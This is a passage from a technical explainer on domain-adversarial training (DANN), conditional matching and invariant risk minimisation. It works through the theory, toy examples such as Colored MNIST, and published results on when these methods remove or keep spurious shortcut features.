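A made-up example with a single feature f shows the effect of the sign change. Suppose the domain classifier's score is 2f plus a constant, and the classifier gives a target image an 80% probability of coming from the target. The derivative of its loss is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 with respect to the score and −0.4 with respect to f. Ordinary descent would raise f, making the image easier to recognise as a target image. With α = 1, the reversed derivative is +0.4, so the step lowers f. For a source image with a 20% probability of coming from the target,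 the signs are the other way round and f rises, so the two images' values of f move closer together.

At the start of training, the domain classifier knows nothing and its gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raise the reversal strength gradually:

α = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1,

where p is the completed fraction of training. The strength is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 at the halfway point. They did not tune this schedule. It applies only to the feature extractor, so the domain classifier learns at full speed from the first step. After training, the label predictor works without the domain classifier and needs no environment label.

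### The original experiments

Ganin and colleagues tested the method on images with three kinds of model. The source-only model ignored the target data, DANN used them without class labels, and a third model trained on the target with class labels to show what was achievable. The results from 2015 are accuracies on the target, in per cent:

| Source → target | Source only | DANN | Trained on target |
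|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits → digits blended with colour photographs | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 |
| Computer-generated numbers → photographed house numbers | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| Photographed house numbers → MNIST digits | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 |
| Computer-generated traffic signs → real traffic signs | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 |
| Office: Amazon product pictures → webcam | 64.2 | 73.0 | not reported |
| Office: digital SLR camera → webcam | 96.1 | 96.4 | not reported |
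| Office: webcam → digital SLR camera | 97.8 | 99.2 | not reported |

In the first four rows, DANN closed between 43% and 80% of the gap in accuracy between the source-only model and the model trained on the target. Office is a small collection of images of objects in 31 categories, so the researchers started those tests with a network already trained on a large image collection. DANN helped most when the source was Amazon pictures, which was the case where the two environments differed most.

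DANN failed to adapt a network from MNIST to house numbers, where accuracy stayed at about 25%. The features of the two datasets remained clearly separated in the MNIST-trained network, whereas a network trained on the more varied house numbers mixed them to some extent. DANN may therefore need some overlap to start from. The size of the gains also depended on the set-up. For house numbers to MNIST, Ganin and Lempitsky reported a gain of 12 points in the first paper, compared with 19 in the later one.

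The gains on text were much smaller. Ganin and colleagues trained small networks to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, treating each of four product categories (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances) as an environment. Each of the twelve source–target pairs had 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. DANN beat an ordinary network on nine pairs, tied on one and lost on two, but its average accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. When both networks started from features learned by reconstructing corrupted inputs, DANN averaged 81.3% and the ordinary network 80.3%.

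The reversal strength is hard to choose when the target has no class labels to check against. For the reviews, Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation. They trained a model, used it to label the target data, trained a second model on those labels as if the target were the source, and tested the second model on held-out source reviews. They then kept the settings with the lowest error. For images, Ganin and Lempitsky observed that adaptation tended to work when the source error was low and the domain classifier's error was high. This check can fail, as in the cow and camel example, because matched features with the classes swapped would pass it.

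### Training environments only

In domain generalisation, DANN can only make the training environments resemble each other. Sicilia and colleagues describe a version by Matsuura and Harada in which the domain classifier has one output per training environment. If the environments are photographs, paintings and cartoons, for example, the classifier assigns each picture three probabilities, and training pushes the features towards a point where it can do no better than assign a third to each. The label predictor learns from all the training environments.

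The original bound no longer justifies this. It contains the divergence between the training and test environments, while training reduces the divergences among the training environments. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, derived a bound for the new situation. In the form that Sicilia and colleagues give it, the error in an unseen environment U satisfies

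error_U(h) ≤ Σ φᵢ errorᵢ(h) + ½ D + ½ γ + β′.

The weights φᵢ are fixed, non-negative, and sum to 1. D is the largest divergence between any two training environments, and γ is the divergence between U and the most similar mixture of training environments. The last term, β′, is the weighted average of the joint errors that U has with each training environment.

DANN tries to reduce D, but γ depends on data that the learner does not have. If U is a mixture of the training environments, γ is zero. It might be close to zero for a new hospital that used the same scanners as the training hospitals in different proportions. If the training environments are photographs, paintings and cartoons and U consists of sketches, γ is probably large before any features are learned, because sketches are not a mixture of the other three. *MADG* (2023) derives a bound that also distinguishes environments inside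 the set of mixtures from those outside it, using a divergence based on classification margins.

Making the training environments more alike may still bring an unseen one closer, although the bound does not guarantee it. Albuquerque and colleagues measured this on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They trained on three styles with their own adversarial method and found that the estimated divergence between the unseen style and the training styles also fell in most cases. The features had apparently lost information about style in general.

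Sicilia and colleagues describe how alignment could backfire. They show that the bound still holds if γ measures the distance to a larger set than the mixtures, which contains every distribution whose divergence from each training environment is at most D. For example, if one training environment is spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 2 and the other over those from 2 to 4, the set includes an environment spread evenly from 1 to 3, which is not a mixture of the two. As DANN reduces D, this set can shrink, and the test environment may end up further from it, so γ could grow.

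To counter this, they altered half of the training images in small steps to make them easier for the domain classifier to recognise, while keeping the label predictor's output roughly constant. DANN then trained on the altered images as usual. They tested on PACS and on Office-Home, which has four styles and 65 categories, leaving out one style at a time and choosing the settings without any test data. These are the average accuracies on the unseen style over three runs, in per cent:

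| Dataset and network | ERM | DANN | DANN with altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, AlexNet | 71.9 | 74.5 | 75.1 |
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 78.7 | 80.8 | 81.7 |
| Office-Home, ResNet-18 | 65.3 | 65.6 | 65.8 |

DANN improved on ERM by two points or more on PACS but hardly at all on Office-Home. The gain on PACS also varied by image type. With the older AlexNet, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 66.3% on sketches but fell from 89.3% to 88.3% on photographs. The altered images added less than a point in each row, and with only three runs this is weak support for the theory. The implementation also matters, since Albuquerque and colleagues list an earlier DANN result of 69.0% for AlexNet on PACS, below the 71.6% of their own ERM model.

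According to *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024), matching features across the training environments promotes generalisation to an unseen one if the labels contain little noise and training also limits how much the model depends on the particular environments that supplied its data.

### Matching within each class

Standard DANN makes the overall distribution of features similar across environments, regardless of class, so it can match cows with camels. Zhang and Gao (2019) call this problem class misalignment in their survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning*. Conditional DANN compares the environments one class at a time. Albuquerque and colleagues describe a 2018 version by Li and colleagues that has a separate domain classifier for each class. One classifier receives only the features of cows and learns to predict which country each cow comes from, and another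 does the same for camels. Each classifier passes its reversed gradient to the shared feature extractor.

Standard DANN trains Φ so that Φ(X) has the same distribution in every environment, while conditional DANN trains it so that Φ(X) has the same distribution given Y. If cows make up half of the animals in one country and 90% in the other, standard DANN penalises features that distinguish cows from camels, because the species helps to identify the country. Conditional DANN avoids this penalty because it compares cows only with cows. The choice between the two methods also affects which shortcuts remain. In Colored MNIST, red is about equally common in both training environments overall but not within each class, so only conditional DANN penalises Φ for encoding colour.

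The conditional version needs a class label for every example it compares. In domain adaptation, the target examples are unlabelled, so the method would have to rely on predicted labels, and wrong predictions could lead it to match examples from different classes.

### Unstable training

In DANN, the domain classifier is trained to lower its loss, while the feature extractor is trained to raise that same loss. A domain classifier that cannot distinguish two equally common environments has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The feature extractor can push the loss above this by making the classifier confidently wrong. The classifier can then lower its loss by reversing its weights, and the two may keep reacting to each other without settling. Albuquerque and colleagues found that the convergence of training with a gradient reversal layer depended heavily on the choice of settings.

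The reversed gradient can also be weakest when the environments differ most. If the domain classifier gives a target image a 99% probability of coming from the target, the derivative of its loss with respect to its score is only −0.01, so the feature extractor receives almost no signal. Ganin and Lempitsky tried training the feature extractor to minimise the domain loss with the environment labels swapped, but saw no significant improvement. With swapped labels, the derivative is 0.99, and a descent step still moves the features towards the source.

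Albuquerque and colleagues made training more stable by changing the domain classifiers. They gave each training environment its own classifier, which separates it from all the others, and put a fixed random projection in front of each classifier to make its task harder. They also replaced the sum of the domain losses with a function that gives more weight to the environments that are still easy to distinguish. They tested the method on brain recordings from 15 people, treating each person as an environment, with three emotional states to recognise. Trained without data from the test person, the method was 55.8% accurate, compared with 52.0% for ERM. An earlier study had reported 55.9% for a standard DANN trained with unlabelled data from the test person.

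Even with these changes, the results depended on when training stopped. With AlexNet on PACS, the method averaged 73.5% accuracy when the researchers chose the stopping point using accuracy in the test environment, but 65.6% when they used accuracy in the training environments. On sketches, the figures were 65.0% and 49.5%. With the newer ResNet-18, the gap in the average shrank to about two percentage points.

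## Which shortcuts does each method remove, and which does it leave?

DANN equalises how often each feature value occurs in every environment, P(Φ). Conditional DANN equalises how often it occurs within each class, P(Φ | Y), and IRM equalises how likely each label is given the feature value, P(Y | Φ). A method can keep a shortcut that meets its requirement, and it will discard a useful feature that does not. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, point out that such requirements often contradict one another. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | Φ) = P(Φ | Y) P(Y) / P(Φ), so if each class is equally common in every environment, features that meet conditional DANN's requirement also meet the other two. If class proportions differ, a feature can meet one requirement and violate the others.

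### Digit and colour

The two-bit version of Colored MNIST shows what each requirement allows. The figures below are calculated from the dataset's construction, not taken from published results. Each pair gives the values for the first and second training environments, in that order.

| Features kept | Same frequency overall? (DANN) | Same frequency within each class? (conditional DANN) | Same relation to the label? (IRM) |
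|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colour | Yes | No: matches the label in 80% and 90% | No: matches the label in 80% and 90% |
| Digit and colour | Almost: they agree in 65% and 70% | No | No |

In each environment, half of the images are red, so a domain classifier given only colour can do no better than chance. A classifier given both bits can use whether they agree, which happens 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the time in the first environment and 70% in the second. Its most accurate rule is to predict the second environment when the bits agree and the first when they differ, which is correct in (70% + 35%)/2 = 52.5% of cases.

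DANN's objective therefore gives no incentive to drop colour and very little to drop anything. A domain classifier that sees both colour and digit can reach a loss of 0.692 at best, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Keeping the digit as well as colour lowers the average label loss by 0.068. Dropping the digit would improve DANN's objective only at a reversal strength above about 24, whereas Ganin and Lempitsky's schedule stops at 1. Even at that strength, DANN would keep colour, the wrong feature, because colour alone predicts the training labels better than the digit alone.

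Conditional DANN can detect the shortcut. Within a class, the domain classifier can predict the second environment when the colour matches the label and the first when it doesn't, which is correct in 55% of cases. The digit does not help it, so the reversed gradient acts only against colour. The pressure is weak here too, since by the same calculation dropping colour improves the training objective only at a reversal strength above about 10. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that matching within classes could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, because the digit shapes and the class proportions are the same in every environment.

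### When the right feature changes

Arjovsky and colleagues object to matching feature distributions mainly because the distribution of the right feature may itself vary between environments. In their regression problem, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, the variance of X₁ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. A domain classifier that sees only X₁ can be right 58% of the time by assigning values within about 3.7 of zero to the first environment and the rest to the second. DANN's adversarial loss therefore penalises keeping the cause of Y here more than it penalises keeping colour in Colored MNIST.

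Combining the variables linearly does not help. The feature aX₁ + bX₂ has variance

σ²[(a + b)² + b²] + b²,

which is the same for σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if a and b are both zero. A non-linear network could keep the sign of X₁, which is positive half the time in both environments. But the sign of X₂ would pass the same test, and either sign alone says nothing about the size of Y.

Matching the distribution of the features given Y has an even worse result, which the IRM paper does not mention. Given Y, X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1 in both environments, so its distribution matches exactly. The variance of X₁ given Y is 5 in one environment and 10 in the other. The method would therefore keep X₂, which is an effect of Y, and discard X₁, which is its cause. IRM keeps X₁ because the average of Y given X₁ is X₁ in both environments. The noise in Y varies between environments, so the full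 distribution of Y given X₁ differs, and IRM succeeds only because it compares averages.

### Shortcuts that reveal the environment

Matching works better when a shortcut makes the environments easy to tell apart. Wang and Veitch discuss a model that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand. The clinics differed in lighting, camera condition and use of eye drops. Staff might leave the light on more often for patients with poor sight, which would link brightness to the disease.

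DANN can remove a shortcut that also helps identify the environment. Suppose half the patients in each of two clinics are ill. In the first clinic, 80% of ill patients and 60% of healthy ones have bright photographs. In the second, the figures are 40% and 20%. Brightness predicts illness in both clinics, but 70% of photographs are bright in the first and only 30% in the second, so a domain classifier could use brightness to identify the clinic correctly 70% of the time. If damaged blood vessels are equally common in both clinics, they don't help identify the clinic, so DANN can remove brightness and keep the vessels.

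*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that a low source error and similar input distributions guarantee a low target error if the inputs have the same relation to the label in both environments. For learned features, the relation between features and label must be the same in both environments after matching.

Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, tested both kinds of matching on images of the digits 5, 6 and 9. In training, each digit had two colours of its own, and the colour was the environment label. Instead of a domain classifier, they used a penalty based on a statistical measure of dependence. One version penalised any dependence between features and colour, and the other took the digit into account. They tested the models on the training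 colours, new colours, and the training colours reassigned to different digits.

An ordinary network was perfect on the training colours but worse than chance when the colours were reassigned. With either penalty, accuracy reached 90% or more on all three test sets at some point in training, though the penalty that ignored the digit took up to 30 passes through the data to do so. This delay makes sense because each colour belonged to a single digit, so features that identify the digit necessarily carry some information about colour.

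The result depended heavily on when training stopped. When the researchers chose the stopping point by accuracy on the training colours, the model scored 100% on those, 80% on new colours and 34% on reassigned ones, which is about chance for three digits. When they chose it by accuracy on new colours, which requires data from new environments, the model scored about 96% on all three sets of colours.

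### Unequal class proportions

Matched features force errors when class proportions differ, as in the example where cows make up half the source animals and 90% of the target animals. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same proportions to argue against DANN, but they say target accuracy would be at most 20%. This appears to be a mistake, because a classifier that predicts "cow" for half the target animals is right on between 40% and 60% of them. Their argument still holds, since a good classifier trained on the source alone would work in the target without matching if only the class proportions differ.

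Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound for two classes:

error_S + error_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Φ)², if d_Y ≥ d_Φ.

Here d_Y is the distance between the class proportions in the two environments, and d_Φ is the distance between the feature distributions. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The proof has three steps:

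1. Applying one classifier to the features cannot increase the distance between the environments, so the predicted class proportions are at most d_Φ apart.
2. In each environment, the distance between the predicted and the true class proportions is at most the square root of the error.
3. The true class proportions are therefore at most d_Φ + √error_S + √error_T apart. Rearranging and squaring gives the bound.

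As DANN matches the features more closely, d_Φ shrinks and the minimum total error rises. If the source error is zero, all of this error falls on the target. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) therefore calls such algorithms "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ. But the bound is loose. For class proportions of 50% and 90% and perfectly matched features, it gives a total error of at least 7%, while simple counting gives at least 40%.

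Equal class proportions do not make matching safe either, because the network can still match each class with the opposite one, for example source cows with target camels. Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which one classifier makes no errors on the raw inputs of either environment. After a simple shift makes the two sets of inputs coincide, any classifier's error rates in the two environments add up to 100%.

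DANN was also trained on pairs of digit datasets with different class proportions. In the four plotted cases, target accuracy peaked within about ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This fits the theory, but other forms of overfitting could produce the same pattern.

Conditional DANN and IRM can each handle some differences in class proportions, depending on how those differences arise. Wang and Veitch show this for IRM with two versions of the two-bit problem. Both versions have four training environments, in which colour matches the label 80% to 95% of the time.

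In one version, the label is drawn first, with a 10%, 90%, 30% or 70% chance of being positive depending on the environment, and the digit bit then copies it with a 25% chance of error. Within each class, the digit bit has the same distribution in every environment, as conditional DANN requires. But the probability of the label given the digit bit changes. When the digit bit is negative, the label is negative with probability 96% in the first environment and 25% in the second. The digit bit therefore violates IRM's requirement, and IRMv1 relied on colour. For a positive digit bit, its output was 2.53 if the colour bit was positive and −0.93 if it was negative. When Wang and Veitch weighted the examples so that both labels counted equally in every environment, the outputs became 1.16 and 1.08, so colour hardly mattered.

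In the other version, each environment draws the digit bit first, with the same shares, and then generates the label from it. The label now matches the digit with probability 75% in every environment, whichever value the bit takes, and IRMv1 ignored colour without any weighting. Weighting by label made the model output zero for every input. The weights reduce the share of matches between digit and label to about 61% in two environments and 72% in the other two, so the digit no longer looks invariant.

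Conditional DANN would fail on this second version too, because among examples with a negative label, the digit bit is negative in 96% of cases in one environment and 25% in another. Arjovsky and colleagues argue more generally that if only the input distribution varies and the labels contain noise, conditional matching will almost always reject every useful feature, even though the raw input already satisfies IRM's requirement.

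Wang and Veitch say that users of IRM routinely equalise the labels, often without reporting it. Their experiments show that this step changes which features the method treats as invariant.

### Which requirement fits which problem

Wang and Veitch derive a more general rule from the causes at work in the data. They assume that some hidden factor, such as lighting, influences the input but not the label, and that its association with the label varies between environments. They then ask which requirement is met by features that the hidden factor does not affect:

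| Causal structure | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the features | An eye disease damages blood vessels visible in a photograph | Same P(Φ given Y), as in conditional DANN |
| The features cause the label, and a varying hidden cause also influences the label | A review's text affects whether readers call it helpful, and so does how upbeat they are | Same P(Φ), as in DANN |
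| The features cause the label, and a varying hidden cause influences the features | Medical tests record both causes and effects of a disease and also reflect patients' demographics | Same P(Y given Φ), as in IRM |

Features unaffected by lighting meet the requirement in their row, but a shortcut may meet it too, so meeting the requirement does not prove that a feature is unaffected by lighting. Enforcing the wrong requirement can make a model depend more on the shortcut. In the structure that suits DANN, even the right features do not guarantee stable predictions, because the hidden cause can change how the features relate to the label.

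It can also be hard to tell which row applies. Bernhard Schölkopf, a researcher on causality, treats digit recognition as a case where the label causes the image, since the writer has a digit in mind before writing it. In the dialogue that ends the IRM paper, one character replies that most labels are human annotations, made after looking at the image. In the original Colored MNIST, either reading gives the same result because the class proportions do not vary. Wang and Veitch favour the view that the label causes the image in many benchmark tasks, citing the finding in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* that matching within classes consistently improved on matching overall.

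### Shortcuts that IRM leaves in place

IRM cannot remove a shortcut that is equally reliable in every training environment. Galstyan and colleagues tested it on a two-digit version of their coloured images and found it no better than ERM. They divided the data into environments in two ways. One gave each digit a single colour per environment, and the other mixed each digit's two colours in ratios of 60:40 and 40:60. Under both divisions, each colour belonged to only one digit, so a rule that predicted the digit from its colour would make no errors in any training environment and would satisfy IRM's requirement.

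A network can also get around IRM's invariance requirement by encoding the environment in its features, because IRM compares environments only at feature values that occur in both. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that networks will do this when the environment predicts the label better than the invariant feature does.

A variant of Colored MNIST tests the idea. Class 1 makes up 90% of the first training environment and 10% of the second, so the environment alone predicts 90% of the labels, while shape predicts 75%. Most class 1 images, a share ρ, are green in the first environment and blue in the second. The same share of class 0 images is red in both environments. In each case, the other two colours split the rest equally. In the test environment, the classes are equally common, and 80% of class 1 images and 20% of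 class 0 images are red.

To stop the network from encoding the environment, Guo and colleagues added a second penalty to IRM, which makes the features similar across environments within each class. One version uses a domain classifier that also receives the class label, as in conditional DANN. The other uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistical distance between two sets of features. These are the average test accuracies over ten runs, in per cent:

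| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| Class-wise domain classifier alone | 30.4 | 29.5 | 25.5 |
| Class-wise MMD alone | 23.0 | 25.2 | 24.2 |
| IRM | 58.0 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
| IRM with class-wise MMD | 67.1 | 58.5 | 49.0 |
| IRM with class-wise domain classifier | 70.2 | 63.9 | 49.3 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.1 | 73.5 | 73.6 |

The domain classifier raised IRM's accuracy by 12 to 13 points at the two lower values of ρ. At ρ = 0.9, neither penalty helped, and accuracy stayed close to 50%, the level of random guessing.

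Matching alone failed because it allows a feature that records only whether an image is red. As the colour shares show, this feature has the same distribution within each class in both training environments, so it satisfies conditional matching. At ρ = 0.8, it predicts 85% of the training labels but only 20% of the test labels. IRM's requirement excludes it, because an image that is not red belongs to class 1 with probability 98% in one environment and 33% in the other. Conditional matching in turn excludes features that encode the environment, which IRM allows, so the two penalties complement each other.

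However, the experiment does not test this explanation cleanly, because shape also violates IRM's requirement. With 25% of labels flipped at random, even an environment containing only class 1 digits would have just 75% of its labels in class 1. A share of 90% therefore means that the relation between shape and label also differs between the environments. Some of IRM's weakness here may come from the unequal class proportions.

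Guo and colleagues also tried equalising the classes by repeating examples of the rarer one, but IRM's accuracy did not improve. With equal classes, the environment no longer predicts the label, but whether an image is red now has the same relation to the label in both environments. This shortcut therefore meets the requirements of DANN, conditional DANN and IRM, and when ρ is above two thirds it predicts the training labels better than shape does.

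## When does IRM fail to find the invariant features?

Some of IRM's failures come from the principle itself. If a representation that uses a shortcut satisfies the invariance constraint, even a perfect optimiser may select it. Other failures come from IRMv1, because its penalty allows predictors that the full constraint rules out. Training can also fail by ending at a useless constant predictor or a network that has memorised its training labels. Adding environments can fix some failures of the principle, but it does not fix the penalty.

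### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed IRM on data with a known set of invariant features and shortcuts. Their model generates each example in three steps:

1. Draw a label y, which is +1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise.
2. Draw the invariant features from a Gaussian with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c², the same in every environment. Draw the environmental features, which act as shortcuts, from a Gaussian with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², which differ between environments.
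3. Combine all the features into an input x, using a function that loses no information.

They assume unlimited data from each environment, so sampling error plays no part.

When the function in step 3 and the representation are both linear, IRM's success depends on the number of training environments, E, and the number of environmental features, d_e. If E is larger than d_e, then apart from degenerate cases, every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the environmental features. If E is d_e or less and the environments' means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses environmental features and has a lower loss than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects a predictor that relies on shortcuts.

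The proof uses a combination of shortcuts that looks invariant. In the classifier, the optimal weight for a Gaussian feature with mean ±m and variance s² is 2m/s². In a made-up example, grass and blue sky each have variance 1. Their means for cows are 2 and 1 in the first country and 1 and 2 in the second, with the signs reversed for camels. Each feature's optimal weight differs between the countries, but their sum has mean ±3 and variance 2 in both countries, so its optimal weight is 3 in both.

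If the animal's shape has mean 1 and variance 1, a classifier that uses only shape is 84% accurate everywhere. Adding the sum of grass and sky raises training accuracy to 99% and still satisfies IRM's constraint. Accuracy falls to 7% in a country where both backgrounds have the opposite relation to the label. A third training country where grass and sky both have mean 2 would expose the shortcut, because their sum would have mean 4 there.

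IRM can also learn a predictor that uses only the shortcut and ignores the invariant features. In the example, grass and sky alone give 98% accuracy in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a purely environmental predictor can satisfy the constraint and make fewer errors than the best invariant predictor. In their toy calculations, this remained possible until the number of environments approached the number of environmental features minus the number of invariant features. Photographs probably contain far more environmental features than any dataset has environments.

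### Outside the training data

With non-linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues found a failure that having more environments does not prevent. They construct a representation that behaves well where there are training data and badly elsewhere. They draw a ball around the mean of each class in each environment, large enough to hold almost all of that class's samples from that environment. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the invariant features. Outside, it outputs all features, and the classifier weights them as ERM would.

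With high-dimensional Gaussian features, this construction incurs almost no IRMv1 penalty. With 1,000 environmental features of variance 1, a typical sample lies about 32 units from its mean. By the theorem's bound, balls with a radius of 39 miss at most about 3 samples in 100 trillion. The penalty depends only on the missed samples and shrinks with the square of their share. The predictor also has a slightly lower loss than the true invariant one, because it uses more information on the missed samples. The number of examples needed to tell the two predictors apart grows exponentially with the number of environmental features.

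If a test environment's mean is far enough from all the training means, almost every sample falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, its error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a small correction. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several later objectives, including one that penalises differences in loss between environments, so switching to a different penalty of this type does not solve the problem.

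The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but gives no reason to think gradient descent would find it. The theorem also requires training environments that leave most of the input space empty. Kamath and colleagues point out that the environments in the construction barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. In two-bit Colored MNIST, all four combinations of digit and colour occur in every environment, so the representation has no empty region where it could behave differently.

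Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM would work as well as IRM if the training environments covered the space of possible environments. Colored MNIST shows that covering the inputs is not enough. Its training environments contain every combination of digit and colour, but colour usually agrees with the label in both environments. ERM fails there, and IRM has an advantage.

### Invariant features that determine the label

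IRM's constraint also does not force a model to discard a shortcut when the invariant features already determine the label. Any representation from which one can always recover the label satisfies the constraint, whatever else it contains. *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features* (Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes the cow and camel problem in this way, since an animal's shape determines whether it is a cow or a camel.

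Suppose shape contributes +1 to a score for a cow and −1 for a camel, while the background adds 0.5 for grass and subtracts 0.5 for sand. The sum is 1.5 or 0.5 for cows and −1.5 or −0.5 for camels. Its sign always gives the correct label in training, so the best prediction at each value is the same in every environment. The sum therefore meets IRM's requirement, as does shape alone, and neither makes training errors, so IRM cannot distinguish between them. But a classifier that uses the sum fails in a vast desert that subtracts 2, where a cow scores −1 and is classified as a camel.

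The proposed repair, from *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021), combines IRM with the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing an input while keeping its information about the label. Nguyen and colleagues describe the method as minimising the entropy of the features, roughly the number of bits needed to record them, and say its theory covers only linear classifiers. In the example, with equal classes and a background that matches the animal 85% of the time, shape has an entropy of 1 bit and the sum has 1.61 bits, so minimising entropy removes the background.

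Nguyen and colleagues penalise the entropy that remains once the label is known. They add β·H(Φ(X) | Y) to the IRMv1 objective, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Their proof rests on three main assumptions:

- the learned feature is a weighted sum of an invariant feature and a shortcut, all with the same variance within each class
- the two are independent given the label
- the invariant feature has the lower entropy given the label

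Under these assumptions, mixing in any amount of the shortcut raises the entropy, so a suitable limit on entropy leaves only the invariant feature.

The third assumption holds in the cow example, where shape has no entropy left once the label is known, but it fails in two-bit Colored MNIST. Given the label, the digit bit has an entropy of 0.81 bits and the colour bit only 0.61, because colour matches the label more often. An entropy penalty would therefore favour colour. The penalty suits problems with clean labels but can do harm where the shortcut predicts the label more reliably than the invariant feature does.

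### A choice between invariant predictors

Even if every predictor that passes IRM's test is truly invariant, IRM can choose the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues built a case with two features, each of which can be −1, 0 or +1. In every environment, the average label given either feature alone is 0.3 times that feature's value, so each feature gives an invariant predictor, but no invariant predictor uses both.

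The first feature is 0 with probability 1/3 in every environment. The second is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ, where θ depends on the environment. A value of 0 carries no information about the label. At θ = −0.1, the second feature is informative in 87% of cases, and its predictor has a loss of 0.461, compared with 0.470 for the first feature's predictor. At θ = 0.3, the second feature is informative in only 7% of cases, and its predictor's loss rises to 0.497, close to the 0.5 of a predictor that always answers 0. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second feature, although the first has the lower worst-case loss.

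Requiring the features and the label to have the same joint distribution in every environment would exclude the second feature. Kamath and colleagues consider this requirement too strict in general, because no predictor can meet it when class proportions differ between environments.

### What the single multiplier accepts

The remaining failures concern IRMv1, whose penalty tests only the effect of rescaling all predictions together. Kamath and colleagues show that this penalty can accept a predictor that relies more on colour than the ERM predictor does.

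Their example changes the error rates in two-bit Colored MNIST. The digit bit is wrong 10% of the time in every environment. The colour bit is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The digit is now the stronger signal in training as well. Under squared loss, with unlimited data, the methods give these results:

| | ERM | Full IRM | IRM with a single multiplier | Always 0 |
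|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction when both bits are +1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Prediction when digit is +1 and colour −1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Loss, first training environment | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Loss, second training environment | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Loss, test environment | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The losses come from Kamath and colleagues. ERM's listed predictions imply a test loss of about 0.30 rather than the reported 0.28, but the ranking is the same either way. ERM and both forms of IRM always follow the digit in their yes-or-no answers, so all three are 90% accurate at test. They differ in how much colour changes their confidence.

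A short calculation shows where the extra solution comes from. Call the prediction a when both bits are +1 and b when the digit is +1 and the colour −1, with opposite signs for the opposite inputs. Under squared loss, the penalty is zero when the average of Φ² equals the average of ΦY. If colour is wrong with probability p, this condition is

a²(0.9 − 0.8p) + b²(0.1 + 0.8p) = a(0.9 − p) + b(p − 0.1).

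For the condition to hold in two environments, the terms with p and the terms without p must balance separately. The terms with p balance only if a = b or a + b = 1.25. If a = b, the solutions are the zero predictor and the invariant predictor, a = b = 0.8. If a + b = 1.25, a and b are 0.956 and 0.294, in either order. Of these four solutions, the one with a = 0.956 and b = 0.294 has the lowest training loss.

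This predictor passes because its errors cancel. In the first training environment, the average label is 0.946 when both bits are +1 and 0.385 when only the digit is +1. The predictor is slightly too confident in the first case and not confident enough in the second, so no single rescaling of its predictions can correct both. The full constraint compares environments at each value of the features separately, so it rejects this predictor.

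Adding environments does not help, since a predictor that meets the condition for two values of p meets it for all of them. The single-multiplier version still selects this predictor as long as colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in every training environment. Increasing λ does not help either, because as λ grows from zero, IRMv1 moves smoothly from ERM's solution to the worse one and relies increasingly on colour.

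The original Colored MNIST does not have this problem. Under squared loss, the extra solutions exist only if the digit predicts the wrong label less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of the time, and in the original it does so 25% of the time. Arjovsky and colleagues' success there therefore does not carry over to versions with cleaner labels. Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure under cross-entropy when the digit predicts the wrong label 5% of the time.

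The failure was milder with real images and neural networks. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method with random settings, and IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss on the new version. For both methods, the network with the lowest training objective had a test loss about as high as that of always predicting zero. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately.

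### Reversing the condition

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the problem to IRM's indirect comparison of environments. The full constraint requires the average label at each output value to equal a fixed function of that value, so the average must be the same in every environment. IRMv1 replaces these conditions with a single averaged condition per environment, which for squared loss is E[ΦY] = E[Φ²]. Both sides can vary between environments, so the equation no longer forces the average label at each output value to match across them.

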